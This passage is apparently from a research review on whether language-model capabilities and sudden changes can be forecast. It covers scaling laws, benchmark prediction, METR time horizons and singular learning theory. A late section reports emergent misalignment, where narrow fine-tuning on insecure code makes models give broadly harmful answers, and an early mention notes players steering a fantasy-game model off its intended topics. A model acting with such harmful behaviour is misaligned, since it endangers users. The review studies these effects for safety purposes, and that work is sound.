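OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known attempt. Shortly after training began, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. It had trained smaller models by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law with a loss floor to their results. The forecast used no partial results from the GPT-4 run, and the final loss was close to the curve.

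Two formulas that fit the small models equally well can give very different predictions when extrapolated by a factor of 10,000, so the forecast could have missed badly. However, OpenAI showed the match in a plot without stating the size of the error, and did not disclose GPT-4's size or compute. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the calculation or check whether a simpler formula would have done as well.

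OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. A model can attempt the same problem many times, and its pass rate is the share of attempts that work. Among models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the pass rates approximately followed

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α·C^(−k),

where C is compute and α and k are fitted constants. The company left out the 15 hardest problems and used the smaller models' results to sort the rest into six groups by difficulty. It recorded its forecasts before training finished. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

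If k were 0.2, the formula would predict that a pass rate of 1% grows to about 31% with a thousand times more compute. But the formula cannot handle problems that small models never solve, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model solved at least once when given enough attempts. This means the method can forecast improvement only in abilities that small models occasionally show, while the dispute over emergence is mainly about abilities they lack.

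An average of logarithms also differs from the usual benchmark score. Pass rates of 90% and 10% have an ordinary average of 50%, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 30%. To turn the forecast into a score, we would need to know how the pass rates vary between problems.

### Predictable averages and surprising abilities

A year before GPT-4, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic warned in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that good forecasts of the loss would not prevent surprises. They compared the loss to a seasonal average and a specific ability to the weather on one day. Any single task makes up a tiny part of what a language model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss barely moves.

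One of their examples was a family of Google models that write programs. The share of generated programs that solved a given problem improved very little as the models grew a hundredfold, then rose from 6% to 13% as they grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters. Their other examples were three-digit addition and the MMLU exam, both standard cases in the dispute over emergence.

Ganguli and colleagues also argue that nobody may know about an ability until someone tries it, because people can give a language model any input. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found inputs that made it discuss any topic. The researchers themselves tried language models as recommendation systems, a rarely studied use, and found that larger models were increasingly able to do the job. Even if abilities improve without sudden jumps, forecasters can't extrapolate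 scores on a test that nobody has thought of.

### When a lower loss does not mean a better score

Many forecasters predict the loss from compute, then use a second curve to convert the loss into a test score. In the simplest case, the score is a linear function of some transformation of the loss, such as its exponential.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often the second curve has this simple form. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues and found a close fit for only 18, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss improved, rose and then fell (or the reverse), varied too much to show a clear curve, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

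The 39% is the share of tasks with a close fit in one set of experiments. Another formula might describe some of the remaining tasks, so the figure is not a success rate for forecasts. Gadre and colleagues had also reported that averages over many tasks follow clearer trends than single tasks do.

The same task can also behave differently in different experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks used in both Gadre's study and a later one by Ian Magnusson and colleagues, and showed three on which the trends differed. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores followed a clean curve in the later study but not in the earlier one, which used fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, scores showed no trend in the later study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the irregular tasks may look irregular only because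 of the models researchers happened to test.

The relationship between loss and task scores also depends on which text is used to measure the loss. Gadre and colleagues had trained models on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on C4, both sets of models followed the same curve of score against loss on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better at any given loss. On a question-answering task called CoQA, changing the text reversed which collection looked better. This limits the earlier finding by Du and colleagues that models with the same loss get about the same scores, because they had trained all their models on the same mixture of text.

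### The probability of wrong answers

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies one reason why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict even when the loss is predictable. A language model spreads its probability over every possible continuation, including many that aren't listed as answers. The loss on the right answer depends only on that answer's probability, but the score depends on whether any listed wrong answer has a higher probability.

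Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 40%. The model is correct if the other three options have 20% each, but incorrect if one of them has the remaining 60%. As a model grows, its probability for the right answer can even rise while its choice changes from right to wrong. If the right option rises from 2% to 4% and a wrong option rises from 1% to 5%, the loss on the right answer falls, but the model now picks the wrong one.

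Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect in five families of models on 12 benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a science exam, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. The share fell to 40% when they calculated that probability among the listed options only, and it fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong. The Brier score, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had earlier used to smooth out apparent jumps, did not restore the correlation, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

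They argue that these fluctuations don't simply cancel when a benchmark averages over many questions, because the effect of a shift in probability between two wrong options depends on how close either option's probability was to that of the right one. They suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option separately. But these probabilities can vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right answer, and nobody has shown that they can be forecast accurately. The measurements also cover only single questions, so they explain why a score can be erratic but not how large the error of a benchmark forecast will be.

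### Predicting the score directly

That error can be small if one laboratory controls how all the models are trained. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted scores from compute. At Apple they ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion training tokens, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. With the number of tokens per parameter fixed at 20, the accuracy Q on each benchmark followed

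−ln Q = A / C^α.

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the accuracy so that random guessing scores zero. The formula has the same form as the metric argument's formula for the probability of getting every token of a long answer right, but with compute in place of model size. It is also close to OpenAI's formula for HumanEval, except that OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates.

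Krajewski and colleagues fitted the two constants to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used them to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. The power law's average error was 2.0 percentage points, and its largest was 5.6 points, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. A broken neural scaling law with one bend, which has six adjustable numbers, had an average error of 2.5 points. Each formula was more accurate on six of the 12 benchmarks, so the power law's main advantage is its simplicity.

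They also report that predicting scores directly works better than predicting the loss first and then the score from it, because errors from the two stages accumulate. They extended the formula to models with different numbers of tokens per parameter by using separate terms for model size and data, and the error on held-out runs was 1.8 points. This version resembles Hoffmann's formula without the loss floor. It assumes that a perfect score is possible, but real benchmarks contain some ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, so they also propose a variant with a lower ceiling.

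These results do not contradict those of Lourie and colleagues. The Apple team used one architecture and a consistent training method, whereas Lourie and colleagues examined a wider range of tasks and compared different set-ups. The Apple team also left out runs that scored within five points of guessing, because small scores are noisy. This is sensible when fitting a curve, but the forecast then starts only after the ability has become visible. The team's forecast also extended to only 6.7 times more compute, compared with a factor of 1,000 in the HumanEval forecast.

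### Reading over an expert's shoulder

A model that can't yet solve a problem may still be good at predicting the tokens of a correct solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, give the model a worked solution from an expert, either a person or a stronger language model, and record how well it predicts each token. They combine ten measures, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's top five predictions, with eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gives 80 proxy metrics.

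They used these metrics to forecast the training of OLMo-3-7B, an openly published model with 7 billion parameters. They predicted its scores on ten tests after 1.4 million steps, using results from the first 80,000. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts based on loss and 5.5 for those based on compute.

One of the baselines was more accurate than the proxies on five of the ten tests. Patel and colleagues describe their method as comparable even on those tests, but on OpenBookQA, a science test, the proxy forecast was off by 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exactly right. The proxies were still more accurate on average for this model. A forecaster could not have known in advance which baseline to trust, and even picking the better one for every test would have given an average error of 3.1 points. The test covered only one training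 run, so it is unknown whether the proxies would have the same advantage on another model.

The metrics were also good at ranking models. Across 18 models and six difficult benchmarks, the best combinations had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true scores on held-out tests, while the loss on general web text had a correlation of only 0.36. This helps a developer choose between models, but a ranking does not show how well the best model will do.

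### A network that forecasts networks

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network, NeuNeu, trained on the published records of 144 training runs. NeuNeu takes a new model's test scores from the first 20% of its training, along with the probabilities the model assigns to individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run.

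On 66 tasks, its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a logistic curve that converts the loss into a score. Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curve an advantage by supplying the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have. But the curve was also at a disadvantage, because it was fitted to earlier models and did not use the new model's early scores. The logistic curve and a broken scaling law both had errors about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar models.

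They also tested a version of NeuNeu without information about the loss. Averaging their published results over ten standard tests gives the following errors.

| Forecasting method | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Always predict the average score from earlier runs | 5.5 |
| Logistic curve, given the true future loss | 3.6 |
| Broken scaling law, given the true future loss | 3.5 |
| NeuNeu without any loss information | 2.1 |
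| NeuNeu | 1.8 |

Most of the improvement over the logistic curve therefore came from the early test scores, which were more useful in this comparison than knowing exactly what the loss would be later. Another helpful baseline would assume that each score stays the same after the first 20% of training, since many scores change little after that.

NeuNeu also gives a range for each forecast. Its 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the results, so they were only slightly too narrow. But it does not explain the curves it predicts, and it needs early scores from the model whose performance it is forecasting. Like the proxy metrics, it can help a developer decide whether to continue a training run, but it cannot predict what a model ten times larger will do before training starts.

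### Reinforcement learning

All these forecasts concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites a more than tenfold increase in the compute used for this stage between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. A law fitted to pretraining alone leaves out the effect of this extra training.

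Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to look for an equivalent law. They measured the pass rate R on mathematics problems held out from the training set, and fitted it with

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. They preferred this S-shaped curve to a power law because its fits were more stable. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted the curve to data from the first 50,000 processor-hours and used it to predict the next 50,000. The measurements closely followed the curve.

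The ceiling depended on the training method. For example, calculating the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Other choices mainly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling. Methods that did better with little compute could do worse with more, so fitted curves are more useful than early results for choosing between methods. But because the ceiling depends on such details, these results are not evidence of universality.

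Doubling the compute is also a weak test of the curve. Suppose B is 1 and training has already achieved 80% of the possible gain. The S-shaped curve predicts 89% after another doubling. A straight line against the logarithm of compute, with the same slope at the starting point, predicts 91%, which is hard to distinguish from 89% in noisy data. After a tenfold increase, the S-shaped curve predicts 98%, while the straight line predicts 117%, which is impossible.

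*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared these two kinds of curve. On average, both explained more than 99% of the variation in the fitted range, and the plateau usually appeared only at amounts of compute that most training runs never reach. Forecasts for twice the compute were reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning, where training was noisier. As with the loss floor, the data often don't determine the ceiling until the model is close to it.

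### Forecasts from published models

Most people outside the large laboratories can't train a series of models to make a forecast, but they can use the scores of published models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan and colleagues infer a few hidden measures of general capability from scores on many benchmarks and use them in place of compute. The approach needs models that already do better than chance on a range of tests, so it is less useful for tests that are still too hard for nearly every model.

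In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked what score a developer could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and good training afterwards. They used data from about 7,000 model versions to estimate the score that 98% of models with similar compute do not exceed. For models pretrained with 10²⁴ operations, this score was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on difficult competition mathematics.

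Researchers fitted S-shaped curves relating benchmark scores to pretraining compute for models from one period, then checked them against models from the next. If a curve still holds, about 2% of the new models should score above it. On four of six benchmarks, the actual share was within two percentage points of 2%. In mathematics, more than 2% of the newer models scored above the curve because developers kept getting better results from the same pretraining compute. When models were grouped by compute, the error in this share averaged 2.2 percentage points across the six benchmarks, compared with 3.6 for a forecast that ignored compute.

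The shape of the curve contributed little to this result. Zhang and colleagues also tried a step function, which assigns one score to each range of compute. By their main measure of error, the S-shaped curve was 21% better than ignoring compute but only about 1% better than the step function. They also compared periods only where the ranges of compute overlapped. The test therefore supports forecasts for future models of familiar sizes, but provides little evidence about larger ones.

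### From test scores to useful work

An accurate forecast of one score may be of little help in predicting performance on other kinds of work, even closely related ones. GPT-4 solved 67% of the HumanEval programming problems, and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, solved 48%. But in Codeforces programming contests, OpenAI reports a rating of 392 for GPT-4 and 260 for GPT-3.5, both below the fifth percentile of human competitors. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of test takers and GPT-4 in the top tenth. OpenAI's report gives no advance forecast for the Codeforces or bar exam results.

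Scores can also mislead if a model has seen the test. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, and left the benchmark out of its results. Even tests a model hasn't seen usually consist of short, clearly specified questions, whereas much useful work takes hours and requires a person to notice and correct mistakes.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tries to measure something closer to such work. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. "Time Horizon 1.1" (METR, January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 89 days since 2024.

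Extrapolating a trend can mislead when its rate changes. At one doubling every 196 days, GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes would have grown to only about 80 minutes by GPT-5's release, well under half the measured value. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. This makes little difference to the trend, because at the faster rate the horizon grows enough to offset a 20% reduction in about a month. Later estimates of the doubling time are nearer four months. For example, "How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?" (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives 4.2 months for the stricter horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time.

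METR's current tasks are also too short to measure the longest time horizons reliably. METR (May 2026), in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models", considers values above 16 hours unreliable and could give only a lower bound of about 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Until METR has enough longer tasks, nobody can tell from this measure whether the trend is continuing, slowing or speeding up. Success half the time also doesn't mean that a user can leave the model to work alone, especially if checking the result takes nearly as long as doing the task.

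### Straight lines and expert forecasts

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it depends less on any single test. In "AI capabilities progress has sped up" (undated), Epoch reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. GPT-4 scored 125.8 and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch's page "GPT-6 Astra" (September 2026) gives a score of 167 for OpenAI's newest flagship.

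A straight line would have predicted that value well. Adding 15 points a year to GPT-5's score of 150 gives 166 for September 2026, while adding roughly 8 points a year, the rate before April 2024, gives about 159. The faster rate comes from data up to December 2025, so a forecaster could have drawn the line nine months in advance. But the same method would have failed in early 2024, because there was no sign in the earlier scores that growth was about to speed up. The spread of reinforcement learning may partly explain the change, although its effect can't be separated from those of more compute or better data using the index alone. A forecaster also can't tell from a predicted score of 166 which new tasks a model will be able to do.

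Experts have tended to expect slower progress than this. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, concludes in "What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research..." (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Its longer-range forecasts are harder to judge. In "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026), the median expert put artificial general intelligence at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The definition is demanding, since the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Faster progress on benchmarks than experts predicted doesn't necessarily show that they are wrong about that date.

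METR and Epoch both plot results against time and fit a line, on a logarithmic scale in METR's case. The fits do not use parameters, training data or loss, and neither trend takes its form from physics. If compute grows by a constant factor every year, METR's exponential trend in time is also a power law in compute, but rewriting it that way adds no new prediction. Scaling laws probably helped to sustain the trends by encouraging investment. As Ganguli and colleagues point out, a predictable loss makes it less risky to invest in larger models, even when nobody can say exactly what those models will be able to do.

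## Can a sudden change be forecast before it happens?

Researchers have sometimes predicted roughly when an ability would appear, either in a somewhat larger model or later in the same training run. They have done so only for models far smaller than today's largest, and only when they already knew which ability to look for. In most work that uses the language of phase transitions, researchers find the change after it has happened.

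### An argument from past surprises

The best-known safety argument of this kind is in *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2022). Starting from Anderson's "More Is Different", he argued that larger systems would behave in new ways that nobody could foresee by extending current trends. He used "emergence" for any qualitative change that results from a quantitative increase, and "phase transition" only for the sharp ones. For example, packing enough uranium together suddenly starts a nuclear reaction, while people in growing towns specialise in different trades gradually. His definition of a phase transition is looser than the one in physics, because it doesn't require the change to become sharper as the system grows.

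Steinhardt gave four examples from machine learning:

- Cheap storage made it practical to learn from data. Warren Weaver proposed statistical translation in 1949, but IBM published its first statistical translation model only in 1988. A gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990.
- Faster hardware and larger data sets let deep networks overtake simpler methods, and translation software built over many years became obsolete.
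- GPT-2 and GPT-3 could perform tasks from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, although nobody had explicitly trained them to do so. On one translation test, GPT-3's score rose from 5 to 25 between 100 million and 400 million parameters.
- Networks that had memorised their training examples later generalised, in the grokking experiments.

He dated these changes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and inferred that trends would break more and more often. But he acknowledged that he had probably picked striking and recent cases.

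He concluded that researchers should rely less on extrapolation and more on conceptual arguments about what future systems might do. In a reply to a reader, he suggested giving the two roughly equal weight, although he himself preferred to give data 70%. He also thought empirical findings often generalise surprisingly far.

The examples show that trends can break, but they don't show that conceptual arguments would have predicted when. Steinhardt offered to bet on further phase transitions and expected future systems to have "weird failure modes that don't manifest today". He gave no date, ability or model size for either forecast. Both have arguably come true, but they were too broad to be a serious test. In a follow-up, he said the next five years should show whether the science of machine learning could find regularities that hold through repeated transitions. He was optimistic but didn't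 specify which findings would count.

### How often technologies jump

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, starts from the history of other technologies. It measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. In 2007, for example, the rating of the best chess program jumped by a little over five years' worth of progress. Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare. AI Impacts had verified about five in an unfinished investigation, and it found no convincing reason to expect one near the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

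This count leaves out measures that start from zero, and many emergent abilities start from zero. On such a measure, the first instance counts as infinitely many years of progress even if it is trivial, as with the first scooter in a count of scooters. AI Impacts replies that if a new ability mattered much, a broader measure that was already improving, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, should jump as well.

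It also considers the argument that a modest increase in brain size made humans far more capable than other apes, so more hardware might do the same for AI. It answers that if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using a great deal of it, so a jump would require those gains to become available suddenly.

The two views are compatible because a single skill can improve suddenly while broad measures change much more gradually. Three-digit addition improved steeply between two sizes of GPT-3, whereas GPT-5's time horizon on METR's tasks was roughly nine months ahead of the older trend, far short of a ten-year jump. A low base rate for large jumps is therefore reassuring about broad measures of progress, but it is little help in predicting whether the next model will acquire a particular dangerous skill.

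### Fine-tuning as a preview

To forecast a skill, researchers need some sign of it in models that still fail the test. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found such a sign by fine-tuning models, or training them further on examples of the task. Weak models that only guess when given a few examples in the prompt can beat chance after fine-tuning. With more training examples, even weaker models can show the ability.

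The method describes each model by its pretraining loss L, because models of different sizes with the same loss behaved alike, even after fine-tuning. It treats the test score as flat until the loss falls to some value E, and as a rising straight line after that:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B.

Here B is the score from guessing and A is the slope. Fine-tuning on D examples changes the threshold to

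E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are fitted constants. To forecast when the ability will appear without fine-tuning, the researchers extend this curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of openly published models. They fitted the curves to partly trained copies of the 3-billion-parameter model, then checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The tests were the MMLU exam, the GSM8K mathematics problems, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. On all four, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one.

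Snell and colleagues then left out the later copies of the small model to see how early the method would have worked. For MMLU, the first model to show the ability took 4.3 times as much compute as the best model used in a successful forecast. The ratio was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. One of the GSM8K forecasts failed even though an earlier one had succeeded, probably because of noise.

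The loss changes slowly with model size, so a small error in the loss corresponds to a large difference in size. By the paper's conversion for Meta's LLaMA 2 models, lowering the loss by 0.15 means going from 70 billion parameters to about 325 billion. At that rate, an error of 0.1 corresponds to nearly a threefold change in size, which is comparable to the lead the method provides. Many of the errors were well below 0.1, so the forecasts were often better than the criterion required.

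The larger models also already existed, so this was a test on held-out data rather than a forecast. The paper only compares versions of the same formula, so it doesn't show how well a simpler rule would do, such as adding a fixed amount to the threshold seen after fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues made one forecast without knowing the outcome. On APPS, a set of hard programming problems, even the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16% at the first attempt. They predicted that the ability would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because it would have required a larger model trained on the same data.

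OpenAI forecast GPT-4's programming scores across a factor of 1,000 in compute, but used problems that small models sometimes solved. Snell and colleagues addressed the harder case, in which small models show no ability, and their forecasts covered a factor of two to four. Their method relies on fine-tuning with examples of the task, so it cannot forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test. They expect fine-tuning to be less useful for tasks that combine many skills, such as a model carrying out long projects by itself.

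### The same model can learn at different times

Even a perfect curve relating ability to size might not predict the result of a single training run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues compared ten Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The models of each size differed in their random starting weights. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers.

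Some of the smaller models never learned the task. The others learned it at widely varying times, with larger models learning earlier on average, and all ten succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters. The probability of the right answer also jumped between neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of a model), so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain the result. Baherwani and colleagues cite Rosie Zhao and colleagues, who found that models of one size often fall into two groups, those that solve a task and those that fail it, as expected near a threshold if skills are discrete.

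Baherwani and colleagues also took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that could do a task and inserted them into the checkpoint before it, which could not. This recovered most of the ability, so the rest of the network was nearly ready and the earlier checkpoint was only not attending to the right tokens.

This means that model size gives a forecaster a probability at best, which is less useful to a developer who trains only one model of the largest size. Chance mattered less for the larger models in this study, but the task was easy for them, and larger models might show the same variation on a harder task.

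### Warnings inside a training run

If the timing of a change varies from run to run, a forecaster can look for signs of it within the run itself. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried this with induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. The paper is a single-author preprint with no stated affiliation. Unusually for this literature, Howe published the forecasting rules before collecting the data to test them, although in the project's own public records rather than with a third party.

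Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed, and tested an alarm for the onset of induction, the ability to copy repeated sequences. Induction requires a head that attends to the previous token, so the alarm went off when a first-layer head's score for doing this reached 0.10. The models acquired induction after 5,650 to 7,400 steps, typically 975 steps after the alarm. The alarms went off in almost exactly the order in which the models acquired the ability. An alarm based on the training loss predicted this order equally well, but it typically went off only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way.

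The change was forecast to occur between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. Howe later replaced this fixed window with a proportional rule, for reasons related to the last row of the table.

| Test | What was new | Forecasts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out runs | Random seeds only | 15 of 15 |
| First blind test | A wider model and less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 |
| Second blind test | A different artificial language | 9 of 10 |
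| Third blind test, proportional rule | A different learning rate | 5 of 5 |

A simpler method is to assume that every new run will fall within the range of earlier ones. For the original settings, this gives a window of 1,750 steps, which is available before training starts. Howe's window is only 300 steps wide, so looking inside the network added information, but only after about 85% of the wait for the change was over.

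The fixed window stopped working when training slowed down, because halving the learning rate made the gap between the alarm and the ability appearing 2.27 times as long. Howe noticed that the alarm still came after roughly the same fraction of the time it took the ability to appear, so he changed the forecast to between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm. An alarm at step 5,500 then gives a window from about 6,100 to 7,500, nearly as wide as the range of the original runs. The proportional rule works in more situations than the fixed window but is much less precise.

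Howe also tested for false alarms by training models that could not acquire the ability. The alarm never went off in ten runs on text without repetition. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, and the alarm went off in all ten runs where induction was impossible. These false alarms disappeared when the alarm also required an early sign of copying. A developer who knew only the original alarm could not have told that it had become useless.

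Results from published models support the order of events but not the precise timing. In seven series of models from the Pythia and OLMo families, the previous-token head appeared before the ability to copy. A rule of thumb might predict the timing about as well. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, reports that Olsson and colleagues saw the change after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in models of many sizes. In the Pythia models that Howe examined, it came between about 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens, so a forecast based on the range from Olsson and colleagues would have been somewhat late.

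Most abilities that worry safety researchers have no known precursor, so a warning signal that requires no knowledge of the ability would help. Howe tried one on grokking. It seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but on new runs it produced false alarms and turned out to detect mostly the experimenter's changes to training.

The same caution applies to *Feature Lottery?* (2026), which tracks a signal from the internal representations of a vision model. When the researchers switched to very small training batches, the signal differed clearly from that of a normal run within 25 batches, while the difference in loss was still indistinguishable from noise. The signal gave early detection of a change the researchers had already made. The altered run later grouped images more accurately, so a difference in the signal does not necessarily mean that something is wrong.

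### The geometry of the loss

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Its central quantity, the local learning coefficient λ, measures how tightly the data constrain the parameters, in the sense that the volume of nearby settings with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ.

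If the loss rises quadratically in every direction around its minimum, a model with d parameters has a λ of d/2. Each direction in which the parameters can move without changing the loss lowers λ, so λ also measures complexity. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) found that estimates of λ in the Pythia models were closely related to how far the models could be compressed.

The theory has its own account of sudden change, which resembles the competition between energy and entropy in a magnet. After n examples, the free energy of a solution with loss L is approximately

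F = nL + λ ln n.

A Bayesian learner, which weights all parameter settings by how well they explain the data, concentrates on the solution with the lowest F. If a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but a λ that is 20 higher, the simple solution has the lower F until 0.01n exceeds 20 ln n, at about 20,000 examples. The learner then switches to the complex solution.

This formula could in principle predict a transition, but only if we already know the loss and λ of both solutions. In a large network, nobody knows the later solution until training finds it. Real training also isn't Bayesian inference, and a network might stay in the old solution long after the new one has become favourable. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested a formula for the rate of such switches in grokking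 and another small system. The formula is modelled on the Arrhenius law for chemical reactions. Some results from the study's experiments on the theory matched known scaling laws, and others departed from expectations.

Researchers mostly use λ to divide a training run into stages. This is part of developmental interpretability, which studies how the mechanisms inside a network form during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes this field from work that aims to forecast or control a model's future behaviour.

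Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated λ throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They placed the boundaries between stages where the curve of λ levelled off. The model learned which token tends to follow which in the first stage, and common short phrases in the second. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth. They found no significant change in the fifth. The boundaries were similar when they repeated the training with other random seeds.

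The stages identified from λ matched the formation of induction heads, even though the calculation used no information about them. But the researchers needed the curve on both sides of a plateau to identify it, and then had to use other methods to work out what had changed. In the theory's standard transitions, the loss falls and λ rises, but λ fell as the previous-token heads formed. Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation of this stage an open problem.

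Other researchers have applied related estimates to models with up to 9 billion parameters, but what the estimates measure at that scale is less clear. The usual method makes random changes to the weights and records how much the loss rises. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found that with standard settings these changes were several times the size of the weights and altered the model's predictions. When they restricted the changes enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only the assumptions built into the method.

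They therefore used a more direct measure of how steeply the loss rises, and compared it with a circuit for matching brackets in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Across 154 checkpoints, changes in the steepness around a component tracked changes in its importance to the task, with a median correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so it is weak evidence about when a particular circuit forms. The analysis was also retrospective, because they used checkpoints from a finished run and a circuit they had already identified.

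### Fine-tuning that turns harmful

In early 2025, researchers reported that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of harmful data, such as insecure computer code, could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. Steinhardt's argument led him to expect odd failures of this kind, but not this one in particular. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts surveyed before the finding was published had not expected it either.

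Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. In a simpler version, they kept the original weights fixed and trained only a very small addition to them. Partway through training, this addition changed direction sharply, and the models' behaviour also changed abruptly. The researchers called both changes phase transitions.

Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, looked for order parameters for this change. They described possible ones in plain English, such as how well an answer agrees with human values or how wordy it is, and had a language model score the answers. They then calculated how much of the total change in the output each one accounted for. This helps identify what changed, because a sharp shift in the output need not be mainly a shift towards harm.

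Both studies identified the transition after it had happened, in openly available models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Neither showed that the change becomes sharper as the system grows, so it could be a crossover rather than a phase transition. Arnold and Lörch did find a possible warning sign. The size of the gradient, which developers can record during training, peaked before the behaviour changed. To use that peak as an alarm, developers would need to know how often it also appears when a model is fine-tuned on harmless data.

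## What did physics add that curve fitting did not?

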